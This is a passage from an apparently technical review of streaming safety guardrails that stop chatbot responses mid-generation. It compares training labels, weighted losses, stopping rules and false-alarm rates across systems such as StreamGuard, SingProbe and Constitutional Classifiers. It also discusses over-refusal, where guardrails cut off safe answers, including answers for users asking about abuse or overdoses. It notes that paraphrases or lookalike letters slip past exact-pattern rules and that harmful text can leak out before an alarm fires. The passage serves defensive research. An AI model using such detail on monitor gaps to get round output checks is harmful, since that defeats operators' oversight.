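The same experiments offer some support for StreamGuard's approach. ProbGuard normally uses the probabilities that the guarded model assigned to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which many operators can't obtain. A version that used only the text had errors of 0.006, 0.016 and 0.029 for the three models, compared with 0.004, 0.014 and 0.023 for the full version. Evidently, a guardrail can predict a good deal of what a model will do from the opening words. A guardrail that reads text can therefore adapt to some extent to the chatbot it guards, but only if its training targets came from models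 that behave similarly after the same words. Kavumba and colleagues' mixture is a reasonable compromise for a guardrail that has to work with many chatbots. An operator with a single chatbot could sample from that one instead, but would have to repeat the work whenever the chatbot changes.

### A Qwen classifier on both sides

Qwen3Guard-8B scored StreamGuard's rollouts, and the full-response Qwen3Guard also scored the rollouts behind Qwen3Guard-Stream's boundary labels. A kind of harm that Qwen3Guard misses may therefore be missing from both sets of labels. The overlap also makes it less likely that StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes only from using a much better classifier.

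Much of StreamGuard's lead may come from copying the classifier more faithfully. On the same six benchmarks, the full-response Qwen3Guard-8B averages 83.6 in strict mode, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 81.9 for StreamGuard. StreamGuard recovers almost half of the 3.2 points that the Qwen team lost by moving to streaming. Its largest gain is on SafeRLHF, where that loss was also the largest.

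The choice of classifier can shift every target. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on an existing labelled dataset, and the models flagged between 39% and 49% of the responses labelled safe. Some of those labels may be wrong, but if they are right, a classifier that flags 99.6% of unsafe responses and 41.4% of safe ones, as GPT-5 did, would turn a true risk of 0.2 into an average target of 0.53 (0.2 · 0.996 + 0.8 · 0.414). A guardrail trained on such targets would stop the poaching response at its opening condemnation. Huang and colleagues trained their own classifier instead, which flagged 5.8% of the safe responses and would give a target of 0.24 for the same risk.

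No independent replication of StreamGuard seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes it in a survey of related systems, then develops an exact rule for text that matches a fixed policy, with no forecasting. Huang and colleagues tested 13 alternatives to ProbGuard, including Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM, but not StreamGuard. A direct test would have to use rollouts from the guarded chatbot and a judge from outside the Qwen family, and count how many stopped responses would have stayed harmless.

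## Training from labels on whole responses

Boundary labels and future-risk targets take extra work to make, while most safety datasets already give each response a single label. Several teams have trained streaming guardrails from these whole-response labels alone. If their guardrails work well enough, nobody needs to mark where each training response becomes unsafe.

### Copying the final label to every prefix

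The simplest method copies the label of the finished response to each of its prefixes. Suppose 400 responses in a training set begin with "Sure", and 300 of them are harmful. This ratio is plausible because refusals tend to begin with an apology and harmful responses with agreement. After the first word, a classifier that reads only the response has the same input in all 400 cases, so it must give them the same score. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when that score equals the average label, 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would stop every response that begins with "Sure" right after that word. If "The" opens 120 harmful responses and 80 safe ones, its score is 0.6, and the guardrail stops those responses too.

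A classifier that also reads the prompt makes fewer of these mistakes, because "The" after a question about fractions rarely leads to harm. An operator can also raise the threshold to 0.9, but the guardrail then needs stronger evidence to stop harmful responses too.

Anthropic used copied labels in its first Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with weapons of mass destruction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The training examples were synthetic, written by language models from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The output classifier doesn't see the prompt. After every token, it predicts whether the complete output will be harmful, and its training minimises

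*L* = *λ* · *L*_next + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *q*ₜ).

Here *y* is the label of the complete output, *q*ₜ is the score after *t* tokens, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy between them. *L*_next is the usual next-token prediction loss, which the team added to regularise training.

At the start of training, *q*ₜ is the classifier's score at token *t*. The team then gradually replaces it with the highest score so far, because a guardrail cannot undo a decision to stop a response. This reduces the "Sure" problem. Suppose a harmful and a safe response, each 100 tokens long, share a harmless 20-token opening, and the classifier gives every token in the opening the same score. If training uses each token's own score, the loss is lowest when the opening scores 0.5. If it uses the highest score so far, a high score on the opening counts as an error at all 100 tokens of the safe response, while a low score counts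 as an error at only 20 tokens of the harmful one. The loss is then lowest when the opening scores 20/120, or 0.17.

Sharma and colleagues found that the change improved performance. They introduced it gradually because correcting only the highest-scoring token at each step can make training unstable.

A guardrail trained on copied labels can avoid constant false alarms. The team tuned an early prototype to be as strict as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later system, the team wrote a much longer list of harmless subjects and reset the thresholds. That system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations.

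The two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Very little of this came from watching the output. In the traffic used for the estimate, an average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and an average output about 600, so the output classifier read only 3% of the text. Since both classifiers were the same size, it accounts for less than one percentage point of the 23.7%. (The estimate assumes that it reads each output once, when the output is complete.)

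Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the system stopped responses early enough, using 10,000 outputs from attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. In 117 cases (1.17%), a judge model found that the text before the stop was already harmful. The judge compared this text with an unrestricted model's answer, so it may have missed some short harmful fragments.

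### Giving suspicious tokens more weight

Anthropic's next system changed the loss so that a harmless opening hardly counts in a harmful response. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model writing the response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first average the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm by itself. If *z*ₜ is this average at token *t*, the loss is

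*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, σ(*z*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/*τ*).

The function σ turns a raw score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1, and the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight. The temperature *τ* controls how much more they get. A very high temperature makes all the weights nearly equal, and a temperature near 0 puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token. The team used *τ* = 1.

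The poaching response shows the effect. The raw scores below are invented, and for simplicity the response has only four positions, all with the copied label "unsafe".

| Response so far | Raw score | Error against the label | Even weight | Weight in the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching is illegal and damaging to local communities. | −4 | 4.02 | 25% | 0.03% |
| … However, | −1 | 1.31 | 25% | 0.6% |
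| … here is a step-by-step guide | 1 | 0.31 | 25% | 4.7% |
| … [first harmful instruction] | 4 | 0.02 | 25% | 94.6% |

The condemnation of poaching produces 71% of the loss when the weights are even, so training pushes its score up. The new weights reduce the total loss from 1.42 to 0.04, and the probe can keep rating the opening as safe with almost no penalty.

In a safe response, most of the weight can fall on a harmless opening. Suppose the text after "However," turns to licensed hunting and scores −4. "However," now has the highest score and gets 87% of the weight, so training pushes its score down. The probe therefore learns how to score harmless openings mainly from safe responses.

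This loss still doesn't specify where the harm is. It requires a high score somewhere in a harmful response, and the probe can base that score on any feature that separates harmful responses from safe ones. If the harmful responses in the training data usually begin by offering a guide and the safe ones rarely do, the probe can learn to give the offer a high score. Only safe responses containing similar offers would correct this, so the choice of safe examples matters a great deal.

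Cunningham and colleagues tested the loss on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. They set every probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of harmful answers the probe let through, and using both reduced it most. The combination also beat the 2025 method of using the highest score so far. But the test counted an attempt as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even after the harmful part. The results therefore support weighting as a way to catch more harmful responses, but don't show whether the alarms came earlier.

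In the deployed version, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic and used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. Its refusal rate was about a third lower than the 0.073% from the team's own rebuilt version of the older system. That is a fairer comparison than the paper's, which uses the 0.38% from 2025. The saving in computing is much larger and comes both from the probe and from sending so little traffic to the larger classifier.

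### Even weights at first, or fixed labels at the ends

The Ant Group team adopted the same idea with one precaution. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, an untrained probe may give some tokens high scores by accident, and the softmax weights would then concentrate training on those tokens. SingProbe's loss therefore starts with even weights:

*w*ₜ = exp(*β* · *q*ₜ/*τ*) / Σᵤ exp(*β* · *q*ᵤ/*τ*), with *β* = min(1, *s*/*c*).

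Here *q*ₜ is the probability of harm at token *t*, *s* is the standard deviation of these probabilities across the tokens in a training batch, and *c* is a constant. While the probabilities are all similar, *β* is close to 0 and the weights are nearly equal. As the probabilities spread out, *β* rises to 1.

Because the formula uses probabilities instead of raw scores, the most suspicious token can have at most exp(1/*τ*) times the weight of the least suspicious one. At a temperature of 1, this limit is a factor of 2.7, while the weights in the poaching table differ by a factor of about 3,000. SingProbe needs a much lower temperature to ignore a long harmless opening to the same degree.

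ShieldHead, a guardrail from 2025, adds a small classifier to the last layer of the model that writes the response and trains the classifier at every token. It treats the labels copied from the whole response as uncertain and revises them during training, a method called label disambiguation.

In *Kelp*, Li and colleagues instead assume that a harmful response starts safe and ends unsafe. They label the first ten tokens of every response as safe and give the last ten the label of the whole response. Two further terms shape the scores in between:

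*L* = *L*_ends + *λ*₁ · *L*_change + *λ*₂ · *L*_fall.

*L*_change penalises every change in score from one token to the next, and *L*_fall is meant to penalise falls in the probability of harm. (As printed, its formula penalises rises, so it matches the description only if it applies to the score for "safe".)

Neither term specifies where the score should rise. If the score climbs from 0 to 1 without falling, the changes add up to 1, whether it jumps at token 20, jumps at token 200 or climbs slowly throughout. As with Anthropic's loss, the guardrail has to learn the position by comparing many responses. The rule for the first ten tokens suits the poaching response, whose opening sentence is about that long. It is wrong for a response that gives harmful instructions immediately, and most unsafe responses in existing datasets become harmful near the start.

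Kelp also has a small memory that carries evidence forward from earlier tokens, and the loss seems to depend on it. On prompts from WildGuard, a simple probe had an F1 of 0.50 when a flag at any token counted. Adding only Kelp's loss lowered this to 0.41, and adding only the memory left it at 0.51, but adding both raised it to 0.83. The memory-only version was trained only on a label at the last token. It scored 0.84 when judged at that token, so it had learned to classify finished responses, but its flags before the end were unreliable.

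### Four losses on one base model

The Ant Group team trained four probes with the same architecture, data and base model (its own Ling-3.0-flash) but different losses. It measured them by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. Token-level AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe token scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

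The token labels come from FineHarm and the two versions of Ant Group's own benchmark, SingStreamBench (a hand-checked core and a larger full set). The last row shows the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which was trained on the boundary labels described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

| Training | SingStreamBench, core | SingStreamBench, full | FineHarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
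| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.948 |
| Kelp loss | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe loss | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, strict | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.954 | 0.899 |

Giving suspicious tokens more weight closes about a third of the gap between even weights and a perfect score. SingProbe starts with even weights as a precaution, but this makes little difference. Its average score is only 0.0003 better than that of the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss, and it is ahead on just one of the three datasets.

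Kelp's low score applies only to its loss, because all four probes used SingProbe's architecture, which lacks Kelp's memory. The Kelp loss did best at separating safe from unsafe responses when each was judged as a whole, with an average AUC of 0.991, so a probe can evidently learn which responses are harmful without learning where the harm starts.

A difference of a few hundredths in AUC can matter in practice. For example, if a 300-token response becomes unsafe at token 101 and a guardrail's score jumps from 0 to 1 thirty tokens too late, the AUC for that response is 0.925, about the same as the average for even weights. If the score jumps thirty tokens too early, the AUC is 0.85. Real scores are less clear-cut, so an AUC can't be converted directly into a delay.

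The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is much weaker evidence, because that model differs from SingProbe in both training data and base model. It also does worse than SingProbe only on the two datasets that the Ant Group team built. The language model Kimi-K2.6 marked the onsets in those datasets and also helped label SingProbe's training data. On FineHarm, Qwen3Guard-Stream does as well as SingProbe, although FineHarm's word labels are noisy.

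In an outside test, *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compared both guardrails on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe responses, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of safe validation responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of the unsafe responses and SingProbe caught 71.8%. SingProbe did better on SingStreamBench, with a response-level AUC of 0.986 against 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Each guardrail did better than the other on its own developer's test set, so neither result settles whether boundary labels are worth having.

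Copied labels do not always make a guardrail stop at "The". The probe with even weights flagged only 0.01% of responses to ordinary questions about subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the same share as the other three probes. Its activations contain information about the prompt, which probably lets it classify "The" as safe there. Copied labels should be a bigger problem when the prompt is suspicious but the response is still safe, and SingStreamBench contains many such cases.

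Even with its weighted loss, SingProbe's scores reflect what is likely to follow as well as what the response already contains. The Ant Group team took 500 prompts, each with a response prefix that was still safe, recorded SingProbe's score at the end of each prefix and had the model write eight continuations for each one. About 2% of the continuations turned harmful in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. The scores may predict later harm partly because the probe reacts to the prompt.

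### NExT-Guard: reading an existing classifier

*NExT-Guard* starts from the idea that a classifier trained on finished responses must already gather evidence as it reads. The method looks for this evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Researchers often find that individual features correspond to recognisable concepts. The *NExT-Guard* team chooses the features to watch as follows:

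1. Collect complete safe and unsafe responses, with one label each.
2. For each response, record the highest activation that each feature reaches at any token.
3. Score each feature *j* by how well it separates the two groups: *s*ⱼ = (*μ*_unsafe − *μ*_safe) / (*σ*_unsafe + *σ*_safe), where *μ* is the mean of the recorded activations in a group and *σ* their standard deviation.
4. Keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32.

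During a live response, the risk at token *t* is *c*ₜ = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ · *v*ⱼ(*t*), where *v*ⱼ(*t*) is the activation of feature *j*. The guardrail stops the response when *c*ₜ passes a threshold.

The scoring rule favours features whose activations vary less. A feature that averages 3 in unsafe responses and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, scores 1.67. A feature that averages 6 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 8 and 1, scores only 0.61. Taking the highest activation in each response relies on the same assumption as the weighted losses, that a harmful response contains a detectable sign of harm somewhere.

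Only the last stage of the method needs no training, although the team calls the whole method "training-free". The underlying classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, had to be trained on labelled data, and the autoencoder had to be trained too. The abstract describes using public autoencoders made for the base language model, while the experimental section describes training one on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of text but no safety labels. Selecting the features then takes whole-response labels, and a variant of the method trains a further classifier on labels derived from the features.

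The underlying classifier's safety training may matter least. When the team used plain Qwen3-8B instead, F1 stayed between about 80 and 85 on three datasets, as long as the features came from the middle or late layers. An ordinary language model therefore seems to contain much of what the method needs, and the labelled examples are used to pick out which features to watch.

The headline result is an average F1 of 84.3 on responses, against 77.0 for the best streaming competitor, Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream. One benchmark accounts for practically all of the lead:

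| Benchmark | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream | Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen (full response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 | 63.2 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 |

On SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard beats the classifier whose activations it reads by more than 25 points. The paper attributes this to information in the activations that the classifier's verdicts don't reflect. But it would be odd for that information to appear on only one of the three benchmarks.

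Another possible explanation is that the labelled examples came from the training splits of existing safety datasets, which the paper doesn't name. If SafeRLHF was among them, NExT-Guard could have picked features that match that dataset's definition of harm, an advantage its competitors didn't have. Scores on SafeRLHF also depend heavily on how the test is set up. *NExT-Guard* reports an F1 of 61.7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B on this dataset, while the Ant Group team reports about 90. Without SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard is slightly worse than Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream on average, which is still respectable for a method that needs no token labels.

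### One guardrail with and without onset labels

*Run One, Get Two* tests boundary labels most directly. In it, Zibakhsh and colleagues present ToRA, a guardrail for language models that run on a user's own device. ToRA runs alongside the model writing the response and shares its weights and its stored record of earlier tokens. Small trainable additions to the upper half of the layers turn the shared model into a safety classifier. On Qwen3-0.6B, this adds about 3.5% to the time per token, compared with 86% for running Qwen3Guard-Stream as a separate model.

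ToRA is trained on labels for the last token of each response and 128 randomly chosen earlier positions. In a safe response, all of these positions count as safe. In an unsafe response, a teacher model, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, looks for the onset of unsafe content. Positions before the onset count as safe and the rest as unsafe. The teacher finds an onset in 88.4% of unsafe responses. In the others, only the last token counts as unsafe, so ToRA must learn to treat some harmful text as safe.

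The next table compares three versions on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe responses, with the threshold again set to allow false alarms on 5% of safe validation responses.

| Labels for ToRA | Training runs | Unsafe responses caught | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 3 | 19.9% | – |
| Pilot without the teacher's onsets | 1 | 85.0% | 25 tokens |
| With the teacher's onsets | 3 | 83.6% | 5 tokens |

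Zibakhsh and colleagues infer that the teacher mainly makes detection earlier, and the last two rows fit that view. The pilot caught about 11 more of the 813 responses, a small difference for a single training run, so there is no sign that onset labels increase the number of detections. The difference in delay is much larger, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

The paper doesn't explain how the pilot labelled the earlier positions, so it is harder to say what the onset labels replaced. The pilot probably did label them, since ToRA caught only 19.9% of unsafe responses when trained on the last token alone. If the pilot copied the final label to them, that could explain the late alarms. Copied labels raise scores before the harm begins, but they also raise the scores of safe responses with similar openings. The threshold then has to be higher to keep false alarms at 5%, and a harmful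 response takes longer to reach it.

The pilot also didn't test the weighted losses, and SingProbe's results suggest that they could change its conclusion. SingProbe learned without onset labels, yet its median delay in the same test was 7 tokens, the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's. However, its detection rate was 12 points lower than ToRA's. The lack of onset labels may not explain the lower rate, since SingProbe also had different training data and read the activations of an unmodified model. Its median delay may also be short because the responses it caught were the easier ones. A fair test would train ToRA with a weighted loss and whole-response labels, several times and on more than one base model.

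The evidence so far comes from one small guardrail, where onset labels brought the typical alarm forward by about 20 tokens, or roughly a sentence, but did not catch more responses. Making the labels took little work, because the team only had to run a small existing guardrail over each unsafe training response. However, that existing guardrail had learned from the Qwen team's rollouts and judge, so someone had already done the work of producing boundary labels.

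## Choosing when to stop a response

Whatever labels it was trained on, a guardrail only produces scores, and the operator has to decide which scores should end a response. The simplest rule is to stop at the first score that crosses a fixed threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, with one threshold for every step, chosen to keep the monitor's risks within provable limits. A threshold that works when each response is checked once can stop far too many safe responses when each is checked hundreds of times.

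### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags one safe token in 10,000, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags a safe response at least once in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

A guardrail that checks a response once, at the end, has a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Checking after each of 25 sentences raises the rate to 0.25%, and checking each of 500 tokens raises it to 4.9%. Checking every token of a 4,000-token reasoning trace raises it to 33%. To keep the rate at 1% for a 500-token response, the guardrail could raise only one false alarm in about 50,000 tokens.

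Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical and usually get similar scores. *PGuard* tested versions of its guardrail that keep a running average of earlier activations. On a safety benchmark, over 95% of the responses they flagged contained at least 20 consecutive tokens with a score above 0.5. Many of those flags were presumably correct, and runs of false flags may be shorter. But if false flags also come in runs of 20, wrongly flagging one token in 10,000 would cause a false alarm in only about 0.25% of safe 500-token responses.

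Repeated checks can still flag many safe responses. Yu and colleagues tested the full-response classifier Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen on the growing prefixes in their StreamSafe test set. Its F1 on the complete responses was 95.3, but it flagged 45.4% of the safe ones at or before the end. The streaming version, trained on prefixes, flagged 12.6%.

An operator can't calculate the false-alarm rate per response from the rate per token, because the errors are correlated to an unknown degree. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) instead measure the rate per response directly. They run the monitor over a validation set and choose the lowest threshold at which the share of healthy responses with any alarm stays within a chosen limit. This share already reflects the number of checks and the correlation between them.

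Zibakhsh and colleagues set their 5% budget in a similar way, on 1,703 safe responses, and their results with a 1% budget show how much extra strictness costs:

| Guardrail | Unsafe responses caught, 5% budget | Caught, 1% budget | Median delay, 5% budget | Median delay, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |
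| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |

All three guardrails lost 23 or 24 percentage points, and their remaining alarms came later. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore has serious drawbacks, so several teams have looked for better stopping rules.

### Waiting for more than one flag

Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard both wait for two flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm, which delays each alarm by one token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this debouncing and describes it as a way to prevent "spurious flags".

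If errors were independent, debouncing would almost eliminate false alarms. With one safe token in 10,000 wrongly flagged, two given neighbours would both be wrong once in 100 million cases, and the false alarm rate for a 500-token response would drop from 4.9% to about 0.0005%. But if the guardrail had the same error rate and flagged the next token 90% of the time after a wrong flag, false flags would come in runs of ten tokens on average. About 0.5% of safe responses would contain a run, and nine in ten runs would be at least two tokens long, so debouncing would lower the false alarm rate only from 0.5% to 0.45%. Debouncing removes brief spikes in the score but does little about passages that the guardrail consistently misclassifies.

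Requiring a longer run of consecutive flags before stopping doesn't clearly help. De Negri and colleagues tried runs of 16 and 64 flags, recalibrating the threshold each time. The longer runs allowed a lower threshold for the same false-alarm limit, but the first alarm didn't come earlier. They tested this on models that get stuck repeating themselves, so the result may not apply to harmful content.

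The delay-*k* rule in Li and colleagues' guardrail, SCM, also waits for several flags, but they needn't be next to each other. If *c*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and *θ* the threshold for calling a token harmful, SCM stops at the first token *i* for which

(number of tokens *j* ≤ *i* with *c*ⱼ ≥ *θ*) ≥ *k*.

With *k* = 1, this rule stops the response at the first flag. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increases the precision of SCM's stops from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowers its recall of harmful responses from about 0.99 to 0.91.

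Precision depends on the share of test responses that are harmful, which is 44% in FineHarm. At that share, the curve implies that raising *k* from 1 to 10 cuts the proportion of benign responses SCM wrongly stops from about 15% to 1.5%, but raises the proportion of harmful responses it misses from 1% to 9%. This is a better trade than the 1% budget in the previous table, although the two tests use different data.

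A larger *k* also lets more text through. In FineHarm, roughly 70% of the words in a harmful sentence count as harmful, so reaching ten flags takes at least 14 words or so, about the length of a sentence. Because flags add up over the whole response, a *k* that suits short answers may not suit long ones. If SCM wrongly flagged one token in 200, independently, a 500-token response would almost never reach ten flags, but a 2,000-token response would about 54% of the time. An operator with very long responses could instead count flags over a sliding window of recent text.

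### Showing only checked text

How much unsafe text a user sees depends on when the stopping rule raises the alarm and how much of the response the service has displayed by then. SentGuard limits this exposure by holding unchecked text in a buffer. In Yu and colleagues' test responses, the pieces that SentGuard counts as sentences average about ten tokens.

At 40 tokens per second, a chatbot takes 250 milliseconds to write a ten-token piece, and SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds to check it. Excluding prompt processing, the user waits about 286 milliseconds to see the first piece, compared with 25 to see a single token without a check. Each later check runs while the model writes the next piece, so the end of the response is delayed only by the last check, which takes 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes faster than SentGuard can check, and the delay to the end of the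 response grows to 102.5 milliseconds. Pausing the model during every check would add 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues obtained these delays by replaying stored responses at different speeds, so the figures exclude the queues and network delays of a live service.

Larger pieces make the wait much more noticeable. According to tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails checks 200 tokens at a time by default, with 50 tokens of earlier context. At 40 tokens per second, a user would wait five seconds to see the first text.

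Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard flags 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences. This figure includes alarms that come before any harm. The false alarm rate, which is the share of safe responses that SentGuard flags at any prefix, is 7.41%. It ranges from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on SafeRLHF.

A buffer helps only if the guardrail flags the right piece. If SentGuard passes the sentence with the first harmful instruction and flags the next one, the user has already seen the instruction. *ADTGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a token-level guardrail raised its first alarm at token 105 of 236, while the chatbot was listing ways to ridicule someone in polite-sounding language. The guardrail withheld that token and the rest of the response, which contained six more suggestions, but the user would still have received the first 104 tokens, including the first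 four suggestions.

For some rules, an operator can guarantee that the text completing a violation is never released. *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, from August 2026, covers policies in which each rule consists of two text patterns. A response breaks a rule once both patterns have appeared. The system checks every chunk before releasing it and withholds the one that completes a violation.

A match at the end of a chunk can disappear when more text arrives. Suppose a rule forbids text that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. If the first chunk is "color" and the next begins with "s", the word becomes "colors" and no longer matches. The system therefore treats a match at the end of a chunk as provisional. If "color" later appears as a whole word and a chunk then ends with "shape", the system withholds that chunk, even though the next letter could turn the word into "shapes".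 The paper proves that the system makes the same decision as a full rescan of the text, however the stream is cut into chunks. In 101,653 test cases, the Python and TypeScript versions always agreed with the rescan.

This guarantee applies only to the declared patterns, which the author restricts to plain ASCII text. Paraphrases get past them, as do words spelled with foreign letters that look like English ones. The author describes the result as conformance to a policy, not evidence of semantic safety. The method suits an exact list, such as internal code names that a company's chatbot must never mention together, but it can't recognise harmful content by its meaning, such as a guide to poaching.

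### Adding a second check

A guardrail can also respond to its first flag by running a closer check. In *FreoStream*, a flagged token triggers a verifier, which is the same small model with an added set of trained weights. The verifier summarises the likely continuation of the response, reasons about it alongside the text so far, and then gives a verdict. The system stops the response only if the verifier also classifies it as unsafe. For instance, a sentence that mentions an overdose might trigger the first check, and the verifier could clear it after predicting that advice on prevention will follow.

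*FreoStream* tested this on four sets of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, average over-refusal fell from 28.4% for the original 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream to 7.2%. With DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. The verifier accounts for the gain, since over-refusal for GPT-4o stayed at 28.7% when the retrained first check was used without it.

Since the verifier can only cancel alarms, it might also let harmful text through. In the tests with GPT-4o, 12.5% of disguised harmful requests succeeded with the verifier and 12.0% without it, a small increase compared with the drop in refusals. A larger guardrail achieves some of the same reduction in refusals without a second check. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream had an over-refusal rate of 11.4% in the same comparison.

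The model keeps writing while the verifier reasons, for up to 1,024 tokens. The text that appears in the meantime is

exposed tokens = chatbot's speed × (length of the reasoning / verifier's speed).

Suppose the chatbot writes 40 tokens per second and the verifier writes 200. If the verifier needs 300 tokens, it takes 1.5 seconds, and the user receives another 60 tokens in that time. If it uses the full 1,024 tokens, the user receives about 205, which is enough for several harmful instructions. *FreoStream*'s efficiency test measures total running time, which can stay low even if a lot of text reaches the user while the verifier runs.

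Holding back new text while the verifier runs would avoid this exposure, but flagged responses would pause for a second or two. An operator would also have to limit how often the verifier runs, because its false alarms add up too. If the verifier wrongly confirms 10% of false flags and a long safe response is falsely flagged five times, the chance of a wrong stop is 41%, assuming independent errors.

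*PGuard*, from November 2026, adds a second check and can also reduce the number of checks by computing a score only once every ten tokens. A token then waits at most nine steps for the next check. The versions with a memory still update it at every token, so each score reflects the whole text so far. If errors were independent, going from 500 checks to 50 would cut false alarms from 4.9% to 0.5%. *PGuard* found long runs of high scores, so the real reduction is probably much smaller, and the main benefit is speed. These long runs also make the guardrail unlikely to miss much between checks.

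In PGuard's two-tier design, the light guardrail screens all responses and sends flagged ones to a separate model that reasons about them. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers use a similar arrangement. On responses from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the first tier flagged 0.215% (about 61 responses, or one in 465), and the second confirmed 0.056% (about 16), which remained blocked. The second tier therefore cleared roughly three out of four flagged responses.

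The reviewer checks only what the first tier flags, so the system misses every unsafe response that the first tier misses. If the first tier catches 95% of unsafe responses and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. The first tier should therefore have a low threshold, even if this produces more false alarms than an operator would tolerate from a guardrail working alone.

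### A million responses

False alarms matter more when unsafe responses are rarer. Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses, of which 1,000 are unsafe. A guardrail with SentGuard's average results would stop 905 of the unsafe responses within two sentences. With a false alarm rate of 7.41%, it would also stop about 74,000 of the 999,000 safe responses, so only 1.2% of its stops would be correct. If the false alarm rate were 0.01% and the guardrail still caught 905 unsafe responses, it would stop about 100 safe ones, and 90% of its stops would be correct.

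The 0.01% is SingProbe's result in a false-alarm test described in the *SingProbe Technical Report*. That test used five sets of ordinary tasks, while SentGuard's rate comes from safety benchmarks, where many safe responses deal with dangerous or offensive subjects. Because the responses were so different, the two rates don't mean that SingProbe is 700 times better than SentGuard.

Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B took both kinds of test, and its results show how much the choice of responses matters:

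| Safe responses | Tested by | False alarm rate | Wrong stops among 999,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five safety benchmarks | Yu and colleagues | 9.3% | 93,000 |
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | *PGuard* | 1.94% | 19,000 |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | *PGuard* | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| Five sets of ordinary tasks | *SingProbe Technical Report* | 0.06% | 600 |

The same guardrail raises about 150 times as many false alarms in the top row as in the bottom one. WildChat is probably closest to what a general chatbot writes, though some of the responses that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged there may really have been harmful. The Ant Group team likewise calls the rates in its own tests "apparent" because nobody had checked every response for safety.

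SingProbe's 0.01% false-alarm rate is an average over five datasets. It raised no false alarms on four of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of responses on the fifth, Dolly, a collection of general instructions. For a chatbot that gets mostly such requests, 0.07% is the better estimate, or about 700 wrong stops per million responses.

Wrong stops also affect mainly a small group of users. If 1% of a chatbot's safe responses concern sensitive subjects and have a false alarm rate of 7.41%, while the rest have a rate of 0.01%, the guardrail wrongly stops about 840 safe responses per million, and about 740 of those come from the sensitive 1%. Many of the users affected may be asking how to recognise abuse or what to do after an overdose, so the guardrail would cut off answers to some of the people who most need them.

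### Setting the threshold

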